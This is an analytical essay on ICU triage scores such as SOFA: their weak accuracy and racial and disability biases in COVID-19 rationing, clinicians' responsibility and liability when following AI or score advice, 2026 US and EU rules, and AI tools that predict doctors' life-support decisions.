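In the score that combines age with SOFA, a decade of age counts as much as 2.6 SOFA points. Under SOFA alone, a 75-year-old with a score of 5 goes ahead of a 35-year-old with a score of 9. Under the combined score, the 35-year-old goes first, with 13.4 to the 75-year-old's 19.8. The combined score was well calibrated, but its AUC in the ten hospitals was still only 0.62.

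Suppose 100 patients like Raschke's need a ventilator and only 50 ventilators are available. With a ventilator, 41 of the 100 would survive; without one, nobody would. A lottery would save about 20 people. If the scores of survivors and non-survivors follow bell curves of equal width, choosing the 50 patients with the lowest SOFA scores would save about 24, and choosing the 50 youngest would save about 26. The four extra lives saved by using SOFA matter, but with predictions this weak, it would be hard to tell the families of the other 50 patients that the hospital knew who was going to live.

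### How SOFA's errors affected Black patients

Miller and colleagues examined 111,885 ICU stays at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Black and White patients had the same median score, but among patients with low scores, Black patients died less often than White patients. In White and Lo's first group, 2.7 percent of Black patients died, compared with 3.8 percent of White patients. Adjusted for hospital, the odds of death were 35 percent lower for Black patients.

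Part of the reason is probably creatinine, a waste product that SOFA uses to score kidney function. Black patients have higher average levels at the same kidney function. They also have chronic kidney disease more often, and SOFA gives the same points for a level that has been high for years as for one that rose overnight. The difference shrank but did not disappear when the researchers accounted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis, and they could not determine what caused it. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found that SOFA, APACHE IVa and a third score all predicted too many deaths in every ethnic group, most noticeably among Black and Hispanic patients.

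Suppose a Black man has the same true risk as a White man with a score of 5, but his creatinine raises his score to 6. In a severe shortage, White and Lo's bands would give the White man a ventilator but not the Black man. New York's bands would put both in the first group. A one-point error can change who gets a ventilator only when it moves someone across a cut-off.

Miller and colleagues estimated how many people this might affect by raising the cut-offs for Black patients by two points, the increase needed for those who qualified for treatment to have the same adjusted odds of death as White patients who qualified. In a severe shortage, the change would have admitted Black patients in another 2,601 stays under White and Lo's bands (15.6 percent of all stays by Black patients), 1,501 under New York's and 1,086 under Maryland's. In a mild shortage, it would have reversed more than half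 of the 669 refusals under White and Lo's bands.

The study describes these patients as inappropriately deprioritized, which seems too strong given its own counts. The 2,601 stays are all those of Black patients with a score of 6 or 7. Subtracting one plan's totals from another's shows that 9.4 percent of these patients died, compared with 11.1 percent of White patients with the same scores and 16.6 percent of White patients with a score of 8. Before any adjustment for hospitals, the error at this cut-off therefore looks more like half a point than two points. The two-point correction equalized the average risk among everyone admitted, most of whom had much lower scores, so it did not show that each of the 2,601 had as good a chance of survival as the White patients ahead of them.

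An error of even half a point is unfair to patients at the cut-off, and a plan meant to rank patients by their chance of survival should correct it. Hermsen and colleagues point out that American hospitals could hardly include race in a triage score. The better course is to fix whatever part of the score is wrong. Adding age helped only a little. In the study's ten test hospitals, SOFA predicted that 13.6 percent of Black patients would die and SOFA with age predicted 13.4 percent, while 12.0 percent died.

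Even a perfectly calibrated score could lead hospitals to deny ventilators to Black patients more often than to White patients. In *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, Sherak and colleagues found that Black patients at Yale's hospitals were more likely than White patients to score 6 or higher, even after adjustment for other differences. They found no significant difference in survival between the two groups at scores of 3 and above. The scores may therefore have accurately reflected more severe illness among Black patients at these hospitals, in which case correcting the score's predictions would not help them. Some ethicists have instead proposed reserving a share of ventilators for people from disadvantaged areas, or using a measure of neighborhood disadvantage to break ties. These proposals give up some accuracy in ranking patients, or at least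 some simplicity, to compensate for the conditions that made people sicker before they arrived.

### Disability complaints

In March 2020, disability groups began filing complaints with the civil rights office of the US health department. One complaint was about Alabama, whose older plan said that people with severe intellectual disability might be poor candidates for a ventilator. Ontario's exclusion of people with severe cognitive impairment was open to the same objection. Its planners had given short survival as a reason for excluding people with advanced illnesses, but a person can have a severe intellectual disability and healthy lungs. The Canadian pilot study could not test whether that reason applied to people with severe cognitive impairment, because no patient in it met that criterion.

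Pennsylvania revised its plan in April 2020 to remove criteria that automatically lowered the priority of people with particular disabilities. Tennessee followed in June. In its guidance, the federal office said that care should not be denied because of stereotypes or judgments about a person's quality of life or worth, and that decisions should be based on evidence about the individual patient.

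The problem remained in the score after the list of exclusions was removed. SOFA includes the Glasgow Coma Score, which gives up to 5 of its 15 points for speech. A man who has never been able to speak because of cerebral palsy, but who is awake and follows instructions, gets 11 out of 15. SOFA counts that as 2 points of brain failure. If his illness adds another 5 points, his total of 7 drops him from White and Lo's first group to the second, although his illness has not affected his brain. Under later settlements, hospitals were told to adjust the score for such patients. This override is sensible because it corrects a known error and applies to everyone in the same position.

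The federal guidance also mentioned age, and many states reduced its role or removed it from their plans. Hermsen and colleagues argue that this was a mistake. The guidance was not binding, no court tested it, and the law on age discrimination is more permissive than the laws on race and disability. They are right that using age to predict survival differs from deciding that old people's lives are worth less. But that distinction might not comfort an 80-year-old who is given low priority, and for some people over 80, a prediction based on the average for their age will be badly wrong. If a plan's only aim is to save the most lives, leaving age out is hard to justify. A state could still decide that treating old people equally is worth losing some lives, but it should say so openly.

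### What hospitals did when beds ran short

Several states activated *crisis standards of care*, the official plans for hospitals that cannot provide normal treatment. Arizona did so in mid-2020, and Idaho and Alaska in the fall of 2021. Activation mainly allowed hospitals to stretch their staff, put patients in unusual places and use substitute equipment. Hospitals did not automatically begin ranking patients by SOFA score, and there is no well-documented case of an American hospital using SOFA bands to decide which patient got a ventilator. None of the 22 hospitals that Hermsen and colleagues studied activated its crisis plan or ran out of ventilators.

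The kidney specialist Catherine Butler and her colleagues interviewed 61 American clinicians in the spring of 2020 and found that shortages were affecting treatment long before a hospital would have declared a crisis. Ventilators were only part of the problem, because a ventilator is of little use without a trained nurse and a bed. A nurse with twice the usual number of patients has to decide whom to check first, and a doctor may send fewer people to a full ICU, but nobody would record either choice as triage.

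The hospital an ambulance took a patient to may have mattered more than any score. Even a perfect ranking within each hospital would not help a patient waiting at a full hospital while another had an empty bed. Miller and colleagues assumed that each hospital would ration alone, although sharing across a region would be better. They doubted that hospitals would share because, according to a newspaper report they cite, some California hospitals refused COVID-19 transfers for financial reasons while Los Angeles County came close to activating crisis standards.

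### Britain's frailty guideline and the tool it never issued

On March 20, 2020, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for England, advised doctors to assess adults entering the hospital on the Clinical Frailty Scale. The scale rates how fit or frail a patient was before the illness, from 1 for very fit to 9 for terminally ill. NICE asked doctors to consider whether intensive care was appropriate for patients who scored 5 or higher. A person with a score of 5 needs help with tasks such as shopping and heavy housework.

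The scale came from research on older people, in whom needing help usually reflects declining health. A young adult with a learning disability may need help for other reasons. A healthy 25-year-old who depends on others for washing and dressing would score 7. Disability groups objected and threatened legal action, and on March 25 NICE amended the guideline so that doctors would individually assess younger people and anyone with a stable long-term disability, a learning disability or autism, instead of using the scale.

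Doctors also drafted a national tool that added points for age, frailty and existing illnesses. A total above eight pointed toward care on a ward instead of in an ICU. The National Health Service in England never formally issued the tool, although copies circulated and newspapers later published details. Local doctors and hospitals had to decide what to do when an ICU was full, because there was no national rule.

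Some UK hospitals did have to choose which patients to admit. Heather Hallett, who chaired the public inquiry into the pandemic, said that hospitals, and above all their intensive care units, had been unable to take some patients, The Irish Times reported in *UK’s NHS ‘teetered on brink of collapse’ during Covid pandemic, inquiry finds* (2026). She summarized the effect on the health service as "we coped, but only just" in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems*.

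The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends that the four governments of the United Kingdom publish a common framework for when adult intensive care runs out of capacity. The framework should include clear triggers, based partly on a national measure of ICU strain, and arrangements for hospitals to help one another. The public would have a say in writing it, and officials would check it against current patient data during a pandemic and report publicly on any use. The recommendation covers ethical and operational principles and does not call for a points system.

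### The case for a written rule

Doctors did not apply the Ontario protocol very consistently when they tried it, although consistency is the most familiar argument for a rule. Doctors' forecasts for the same patient vary widely, and it seems wrong for anyone's place in the queue to depend on who is on duty. In the pilot study, four doctors applied the protocol in pairs, and a third doctor had to settle 55 percent of cases, when the target was below 5 percent. Most of the disagreement came from one pair. Better training might reduce it, but three of the four doctors had already helped to write the protocol, and they had a calculated SOFA score in front of them.

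A rule can also spare bedside doctors from choosing between their own patients, since someone else can apply it. This helps exhausted staff and lets each doctor keep acting for her own patient. But everyone involved may then treat the score as the decision-maker. A doctor who removes a ventilator because the patient is coded "blue" in a table may never ask whether that patient is likely to recover.

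The best argument for a written rule is that other people can inspect it and object to it. Miller and colleagues could estimate how many Black patients would lose their place only because the cut-offs were public. Disability groups could point to a line in Alabama's plan, and NICE corrected its guideline within five days of publishing it. Nobody can inspect a hundred unrecorded choices by tired doctors, who may have the same biases or worse ones. Researchers also need a rule to test, because without one they have no list of refused patients and cannot count how many would have lived.

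Critics can object that an open rule can still be a bad one. When a score's AUC is close to 0.5, a lottery would be just as consistent and open, save almost as many lives, and give everyone an equal chance of getting a ventilator. This objection is convincing for New York's bands when applied to the COVID-19 patients that Hermsen and colleagues studied. It is weaker for a disaster that fills ICUs with a wider mix of patients, in whom SOFA predicts death better. A plan could rank patients only when the score reliably shows that their chances of survival clearly differ, and otherwise use a lottery.

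Some newer rules fit COVID-19 better than Ontario's did. A French protocol relied mainly on a patient's health before the infection, then on the SOFA score and how it changed, and waited 7 to 10 days before revising a patient's priority. The longer wait would have helped the woman with influenza, who lost her ventilator after five days. *Validation of a pre-established triage protocol for critically ill patients*, another test on past patients' records, concluded that the protocol could save more lives when ICUs were full. But nobody has shown in a real shortage that any of these protocols saves more lives than doctors' judgment.

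Much of the field still rests on opinion. *Allocation of intensive care resources during an infectious disease outbreak*, a review of work published up to 2020, found 52 different triage protocols, and 48 of the 83 articles it covered were expert opinion, consensus statements or similar discussion. The American guidance of March 2026 was an attempt to reduce this reliance on opinion. According to Hermsen and colleagues, SOFA was still the main basis of most American protocols in 2025.

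Ontario's planners intended their cut-offs to last only for the first days or weeks of a pandemic, until a central committee could revise them using patient outcomes. During COVID-19, researchers supplied such data far too slowly for this. Raschke's last patients entered his study in August 2020, but his finding that SOFA predicted deaths less well than age did was not published until February 2021, after the winter wave had peaked.

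## Who answers for a decision that followed a score

Critics of severity scores suspect that doctors use them to avoid responsibility for decisions, but researchers have hardly studied how often this happens. There is better evidence that doctors are under pressure to follow a computer's advice. When a patient is harmed, mock jurors tend to judge a doctor more harshly if she went against that advice. Doctors also risk being blamed for a system they had little power to check or change.

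### Cover, evidence and shared burdens

A doctor uses a score as *cover* when she cites it to avoid answering for a decision she made, or should have made, on other grounds. Suppose she stops treating a man whose predicted risk of death is 92 percent. If she stopped because the unit was full but tells his family only about the 92 percent, she is using the score as cover. If the prediction changed her mind and she can explain why it is reliable for patients like him, she has used it as evidence, as she would a scan. If she had already concluded that he was dying, she can tell the family so and add that the score supports her judgment. She still answers for the decision, though the score's support may make a painful choice easier to bear.

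To help tell these cases apart, we can ask whether she would have decided the same way without the score and whether she could give reasons for the decision without mentioning it.

| | She has other reasons | She has no other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Same decision without the score** | The score confirmed her judgment, and is cover only if she hides her own reasons behind it | She acted on habit or a hunch, and citing the score makes the decision look better founded than it was |
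| **Different decision without the score** | The score tipped a close decision | She deferred to the score, and has to defend its accuracy for this patient |

A doctor can be right to act on a test result even if she could not justify the decision without it. When she treats a patient because of a blood test, nobody would accuse her of using the test to avoid responsibility. But a severity score can never be the whole reason for stopping treatment. A doctor who cites only an 8 percent chance of survival has left out her own judgment that this chance is not worth another two weeks on a ventilator.

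The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what the doctor would otherwise have decided, and she may not know herself. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors and divided the fault for harm involving generative AI. Some then learned of a legal rule under which a small change in the victim's share of the fault could cause a large jump in compensation. Learning the rule rarely changed their findings. When it did, they tended to justify the change with a new argument or factual assumption unrelated to the rule. A doctor could just as sincerely attribute her decision to a score when it had another cause. It is easier to check whether the score changed her decision if she writes down her own judgment before she sees it.

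### How often do doctors hide behind scores?

Nobody seems to have measured how often clinicians use a severity score to avoid answering for a decision. The closest evidence comes from a few studies of related questions, which can't show whether the practice is common or rare.

In *Intensive Care* (1992), the sociologist Robert Zussman studied how ICU staff applied medical ethics in practice. He found that doctors often overrode patients' wishes, justified this as serving the patients' best interests, and kept control of the decision. Citing "best interests" let them avoid an argument without using a score, so taking scores away would not stop doctors from evading questions. But the book is mainly about ethics, and it appeared before hospitals had electronic records that could show a prediction for every patient.

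*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) provides some evidence of motive from interviews with ten doctors. All ten worried that colleagues would rely on AI without thinking critically, which could amount to negligence. One said that following institutional guidelines "protects you from liability," and a doctor who wanted to avoid blame would want the same protection from a score. Another worried that a record of whether he had accepted or rejected the AI's advice could affect his own liability. If many doctors share that worry, a hospital that keeps such records to hold them accountable may instead encourage them to accept the advice. Ten interviews cannot show how many doctors share it, and these were about AI in general, not predictions of death.

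Patients' notes are poor evidence of whether doctors use severity scores as cover for their decisions. A search for mentions of a score would find the honest doctors who explained how they used it, but it would miss any who followed it without saying so, as some probably did in the British head injury study. The weak link between severity scores and withdrawal in Cook's 15 ICUs doesn't show whether doctors use scores as cover either. A doctor who does so has decided on other grounds, so her cases would also show a weak link.

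Even the best-known public case is a doubtful example of a doctor using a score to avoid responsibility. Bihari, of Guy's Hospital, said on television that he wanted to use the program because of budget cuts. Someone trying to avoid responsibility would have cited the program's predictions and not mentioned the budget.

### Moving the decision away from the bedside

Some pandemic plans deliberately took responsibility away from the treating doctor. Under New York's 2015 guideline, a triage officer or committee decides whether the patient gets a ventilator, using clinical data that the treating doctor sends. Hospital policies based on White and Lo's framework also gave this job to a doctor who was not caring for the patient.

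A separate officer leaves each doctor free to act for her own patient and can also compare all the patients who are waiting, which no single bedside doctor can do.

Courts separate lawyers from judges for similar reasons, but a judge hears arguments and explains the verdict. A triage officer who works only from a data sheet may not learn that a man's cerebral palsy makes his coma score misleading. His own doctor knows this but no longer makes the decision. Under the model policy based on White and Lo's framework, a family could appeal an initial refusal only by claiming that the triage team had miscalculated the patient's priority, not by arguing that the score didn't suit the patient. The policy allowed broader appeals when the team wanted to take a ventilator from a patient already using it.

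Legal immunity shifts responsibility further. A doctor who takes a ventilator from a patient who still wants it to give to someone else ordinarily risks a lawsuit and perhaps a criminal charge. In April 2020, New York protected hospitals and their staff from most such claims if they had acted in good faith. The law did not protect gross negligence, but decisions resulting from a shortage of staff or resources did not count as gross negligence. Legislators narrowed the law that August and repealed it in April 2021.

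Without some legal protection, frightened doctors might never take a ventilator from one patient to give to another, so whoever arrived first would keep it regardless of need. That would also be a triage rule, and probably a worse one. But a lawsuit is one of the few ways a family can make a hospital hand over its records and explain itself. With both a triage officer and immunity, the family would have nobody to question, because the treating doctor could truthfully say that the officer decided, the officer that he applied the state's table, and the state's planners that they never met the patient.

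The relief is worth having if a named officer can depart from the score and has to give the family reasons. A state could also protect a doctor who followed the plan in good faith from damages, and still require the hospital to justify each refusal in writing. There is no good evidence of how well any of this works, because hospitals hardly ever used formal triage by score during COVID-19. Nobody knows whether triage officers would spare doctors much distress, or what families would think of them.

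### Blaming the person nearest the machine

The opposite injustice is to blame someone for the behavior of an automated system they had little control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this can happen. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a *moral crumple zone* protects the technology, in Elish's words, "at the expense of the nearest human operator." Memex's *Moral crumple zones* gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane, and the safety driver of an Uber self-driving car.

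A hospital could easily create such a role. For example, a model might flag patients as well enough to leave the ICU, and a junior doctor might have ten minutes at night to review twelve names, without having been told how the model was built or how often it is wrong. If she approves the list and one of the patients dies on an ordinary ward, the hospital can truthfully say that a doctor made the final decision, even though her approval was mostly a formality.

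A senior doctor who withdraws life support is usually in a different position. She may have had days to examine the patient, colleagues to consult and full authority to ignore the score. If she blames the model after a wrong decision, she is using it to avoid responsibility. How much blame a person deserves depends on what she could have found out and changed, which her job title or signature doesn't reliably show. Ontario's protocol, which allowed overrides only in rare circumstances, left bedside doctors with much less control than an ordinary ICU does.

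The law may push blame toward the doctor even when the software is at fault. *Explainability matters* (2025) notes that a patient may find it easier to sue the doctor or hospital, because it can be hard to prove that an AI system was defective or that the defect caused the harm. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, about a third of mock jurors initially assigned some fault to the AI system. After learning that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, they often moved that share to the user or the victim. The experiment was small and not about medicine, but it suggests that when people cannot assign fault to a machine, they do not necessarily assign it to the company or hospital that put the machine into use.

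### How mock jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

Few malpractice cases about AI have reached a verdict, so researchers use invented ones. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 survey of 2,000 American adults. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor gave her either the standard dose of a drug or a dose five times as high. An AI system had recommended one of the two doses, and the dose the doctor chose harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

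Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, while American juries consist of laypeople. These are the average ratings:

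| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Both papers emphasize the contrast between accepting and rejecting the same advice. But a doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose also gives an unusual one, and she may be faulted for either choice. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI. Among Americans in 2023, the AI's agreement with the doctor added 0.42 points, whichever dose she gave, compared with 1.22 points in 2020.

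Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American result as a replication. The pattern did recur, but on this comparison the effect was only about a third as large. Americans may have become less impressed by AI in those three years. But the drop may not reflect a real change in attitudes, because the question's wording changed slightly and the researchers excluded almost half of the American participants in the later survey, mainly for not finishing it or failing attention checks.

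German doctors rated an unusual dose about the same as the standard one when the AI had recommended it. Without the AI's support, they rated the unusual dose 0.76 points lower. An AI recommendation could therefore help to excuse an unusual treatment in the eyes of doctors, who advise German courts. German laypeople rated an unusual dose almost the same with or without the AI's support.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which members of the public judged whether a radiologist who had missed an abnormality was liable. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, they were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if an AI system had detected the abnormality, but less so if they also learned the AI's error rates. AZmed, which promotes its own radiology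 AI, reports that 72.9 percent found against the radiologist when the AI had disagreed.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a later study by the same research group, from 2026, in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI system had flagged. Nearly 75 percent found that he had failed in his duty to the patient when he had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53 percent when he had looked both before and after. If the two groups were equal in size, the true difference is probably between about 11 and 33 percentage points.

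The radiologist was equally wrong in both cases, and the patient suffered the same brain damage. Jurors apparently gave him credit for forming his own opinion first, or perhaps simply for making more effort. An independent first reading also helps show whether a doctor would have made the same decision without the computer. But a hospital could turn it into a formality that protects staff without helping patients. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether the second reading would reduce blame when the AI also misses the problem.

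Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because, if they are wrong, "this will be used against you." Deferring to the AI may lead to unnecessary scans and anxious patients in radiology, but if an ICU doctor defers to a prediction of death, a patient who could have survived may die.

No experiment here asked jurors about withdrawing life support, where doctors could have a stronger incentive to follow a prediction of death. A missed brain bleed eventually comes to light, but a false prediction of death rarely does once a doctor has acted on it and turned off the ventilator. She can also cite the prediction in her defense. If she withdraws treatment despite a hopeful prediction, the family can use it as evidence against her, which is a useful safeguard. Fear of lawsuits can also push doctors toward continuing treatment, so it isn't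 clear which pressure would be stronger in a real ICU.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The main US federal rule on these tools addresses discrimination. Section 92.210 of a rule in the Federal Register (2024) applies to "patient care decision support tools" used by health programs that receive federal money. These programs must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use traits such as race, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, the rule also covers non-software tools such as flowcharts for triage, so a SOFA table on paper would presumably count.

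APACHE gives points for age, so a hospital checking its inputs for protected traits would find one. SOFA does not use race, but its errors for Black patients probably come partly from creatinine, one of its inputs. A hospital that checked only the list of inputs would miss those errors, although the rule's general ban on discrimination still applies.

It is uncertain how firmly the government will enforce the rule. Hospitals had to comply by May 1, 2025, but the American College of Radiology reported that changing priorities and a reorganization had made the intentions of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) less clear. In June 2026, HHS announced that a court had struck down the wider rule's provisions on gender identity and that the department would continue to enforce the protections for race, age and disability. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*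 (2026) explains that in October HHS ended the use of *disparate impact*, meaning unequal results without proof of intent, to establish discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. The decision-tools rule rests on a different law, but that law takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI. The change may therefore make it harder to challenge a score like SOFA, since nobody chose creatinine to disadvantage Black patients.

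Doctors may also find it harder to learn how a prediction works. From January 2025, certified health record software with a predictive tool had to disclose 31 facts about it, including its intended use, its known limits and how its makers validated it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a federal rule completed on October 26, 2026, drops this requirement. Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts. If a hospital does not, its doctors will struggle to defend relying on a score, and it will be less fair to blame them for the score's mistakes.

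Some states require a human to make or check certain decisions. A California law that took effect in January 2025 requires a doctor or other qualified clinician to decide when a health insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, so AI alone can't do it. A Texas law from later that year allows practitioners to use AI advice on diagnosis and treatment if they review the records the AI produces. Neither law was written for decisions about life support, and a clinician who approves a long list of recommendations every hour may satisfy the wording of either without judging any of the cases.

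The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems for emergency patient triage as high-risk, so they are legal but must meet standards for accuracy and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would not let a company avoid this category just by having a human approve the output. The draft includes software that ranks patients in an emergency department but excludes software that estimates healing time to help manage beds, although in a full hospital an estimate of three more weeks could count against a patient. Secure Privacy says the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

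None of these high-risk requirements apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the uses on the Act's list, such as emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including many medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a further proposal to move the AI requirements for medical devices into the device rules.

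The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. This right covers the uses the Act lists as high-risk, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A model that predicts death in the ICU would probably be a medical device, and it might not count as emergency triage, which is on the list. In that case, a family could demand an explanation under the Act if software had lowered a patient's priority in the emergency department, but not if it had contributed to a decision to turn off his ventilator.

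## AI systems that advise on life support and scarce organs

A severity score predicts only whether a patient will die. Newer AI systems also predict what an unconscious patient would want, or what doctors would decide. Accuracy means something different for each kind of prediction, and a system can be good at one while giving little guidance on the others. Researchers have tested most of the newer systems on invented cases or old records, not in actual decisions about patients' care.

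### Three predictions about one patient

Suppose a man of 70 has been on a ventilator for two weeks and cannot communicate. Three programs make predictions about him:

| Prediction | What would show that it is accurate | What it adds to the decision |
|---|---|---|
| He has a 30% chance of surviving | How many similar patients survive with continued treatment | What treatment can achieve |
| There is an 80% chance that he would refuse further treatment | What he, or people like him, chose while able to decide | What he would accept |
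| 60% of ICU doctors would withdraw the ventilator | What doctors choose when they see the same case | Whether a decision would be unusual |

All three could be accurate and still support different decisions, for example if his chance of survival were good but he had always said he would never want to live in a nursing home.

The prediction of what doctors would choose is the easiest to check, because researchers can ask more doctors. It also has the least moral weight, since a competent patient's refusal normally settles the matter, whatever doctors would choose in his place. When a patient is unconscious, researchers can check a prediction of his wishes only against something he said earlier, usually about an imagined illness. A prediction of survival is easy to check unless doctors have acted on it by withdrawing treatment.

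### The behavior AI system in Amsterdam

*Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts what doctors would decide about life support. The researchers built it with doctors from two Amsterdam hospitals: Amsterdam UMC, an academic center, and OLVG, a teaching hospital. Dutch law allows doctors to withdraw treatment they consider futile, but futility has no uniform definition.

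The system relies on a *discrete choice experiment*, a method that economists developed to infer what people value from their choices. A group of ICU specialists first listed 12 criteria that they thought mattered, such as age, frailty and expected lung damage. Software combined different levels of these criteria into 25 invented patients, so that the effect of each criterion could be separated from the rest. For every patient, 26 specialists and 10 doctors in specialist training chose whether to continue life support, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it.

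A statistical model then gave each criterion two weights, one for continuing and one for the trial, both relative to withdrawal. Adding up a patient's weights gives a total V for each option, with V fixed at 0 for withdrawal. The predicted share of doctors who would choose an option is

share = e^V(option) / (e^V(continue) + e^V(trial) + 1)

Take an invented woman of 70 who was fairly fit before her illness and had more than five years to live. She is neither improving nor getting worse, is not suffering much, and will probably have moderate lung damage and mild to moderate heart and neurological problems. Her family thinks she might accept the resulting disability. The published weights give her 1.85 for continuing and 1.38 for the trial, which produce the shares in the top row. The other rows change one fact about her:

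| Patient | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described, aged 70 | 56% | 35% | 9% |
| Aged 40 | 90% | 10% | Under 1% |
| Aged 85 | 28% | 43% | 29% |
| Aged 70, disability most likely unacceptable to her | 13% | 32% | 55% |

The doctor using the system sees the predicted shares, with criteria that favor continuing in green and those that favor withdrawal in red. Thoral and colleagues chose to show a percentage instead of a recommendation, partly to reduce the pressure to follow the majority. But "9 percent" is easy to misread as a poll. The model estimated it from choices about other invented patients, and nobody has judged this woman's case. Because the model gives every doctor the same weights, the figure also doesn't show whether 9 percent of doctors would firmly choose withdrawal or most would be slightly tempted by it.

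### How well does the model fit?

Thoral and colleagues report a McFadden's ρ² of 0.25, which they call a good fit. This statistic compares the model with guessing. For each choice, one takes the probability that the model gave to the option the doctor actually picked, and adds up the logarithms. Guessing among three options gives 900 × ln(1/3) = −989 for the 900 choices, and the model reached −716. The formula is

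ρ² = 1 − (−716 / −989) = 0.28

and a penalty for the model's 26 adjustable numbers lowers it to 0.25.

Researchers who use choice models usually consider values of 0.2 to 0.4 good. On average, the model gave the chosen option a probability of about 45 percent (a geometric mean), compared with 33 percent for guessing. No model of the group could get close to 100 percent, since the doctors disagreed with one another. But if doctors picked one option more often than the others, a model based only on that would also beat guessing. And the 45 percent comes from the same choices that Thoral and colleagues used to fit the model, so it would probably be lower for new doctors.

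The 12 criteria also do not include diagnosis or chance of survival, which may help explain why age had such a large effect even among patients with the same frailty and life expectancy. Doctors may have used age to guess who would survive, or they may have thought that older people should get less treatment. Only the first reason is a medical forecast, but the doctors' choices don't show which reason they had.

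Several of the other criteria are forecasts by the doctor who fills in the form, such as how badly the patient's heart and lungs will work after intensive care. The BioVent study found that ICU staff underestimated survival. If they are equally pessimistic about disability, their forecasts will raise the system's figure for the share of colleagues who would withdraw treatment, and the doctor may take that figure as independent support.

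The system is more convincing as a way for doctors to study their own habits. In the planning sessions, the doctors said the expected length of stay would influence them, but it had no measurable effect on their choices. Thoral and colleagues expected frailty to matter more, relative to age, than it did. The doctors in training gave frailty much more weight than the specialists did, and the two groups could discuss this difference before they next disagree about a patient. The two hospitals did not differ significantly, though 36 doctors in one city are too few to rule out a difference.

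### Is agreement among doctors evidence that a decision is right?

The majority view of a group of doctors can be more reliable than one doctor's judgment if the question has a factual answer and the doctors reach their views independently. Suppose each of 35 doctors has a 60 percent chance of correctly judging whether a patient will survive. If their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 89 percent of the time. But if a shared bias lowers each doctor's chance to 40 percent, the majority will be right only about 11 percent of the time, which is worse than any one doctor.

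ICU doctors in one city tend to make related errors because they trained in similar hospitals and saw similar patients die after similar decisions. Much of what the Amsterdam doctors decided also had no factually correct answer for them to converge on. Whether six months of rehabilitation is worth a one in five chance of going home depends on the patient who would have to go through it, so a poll of 35 doctors does not settle the question.

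*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (2025) shows that agreement within a group is weak evidence that its answers are right. It compared a panel of doctors with three AI language models on 44 ethics cases, measuring agreement by kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The doctors agreed with one another at 0.77 and the models at 0.73, but the models' agreement with the doctors' consensus ranged from 0 to 0.32. If the cases had right answers, at least one of the groups must often have agreed on a wrong one.

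The researchers then adjusted the models, and agreement with the panel of doctors rose to between 0.73 and 0.82. That is an improvement if the panel was right, but the adjustment would presumably have raised agreement just as much if the panel had been wrong.

*Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions* (2026) compared the advice of two language-model systems with doctors' decisions about when patients could leave the ICU. The system given prompts written for the task agreed with the doctors more often than the uncustomized one. But doctors vary widely in when they discharge patients, so a model that disagrees with one doctor may be making the decision another would have made.

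Thoral and colleagues note that in many places the professional standard legally determines whether treatment counts as futile. A doctor who knows that 90 percent of her colleagues would continue treatment therefore has good reason to pause before withdrawing it, and should at least ask what they might have noticed. But patients may not share that standard. In similar experiments elsewhere, members of the public chose withdrawal more often than doctors and nurses did, and Thoral and colleagues recommend testing their model with the public and patient groups.

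### Language models that forecast death

A language model can also produce a probability of death when a doctor asks for one. Researchers fitted APACHE II's equation to thousands of recorded outcomes, but a general language model has had no comparable fit to ICU patients, so its percentage may be little more than a plausible number.

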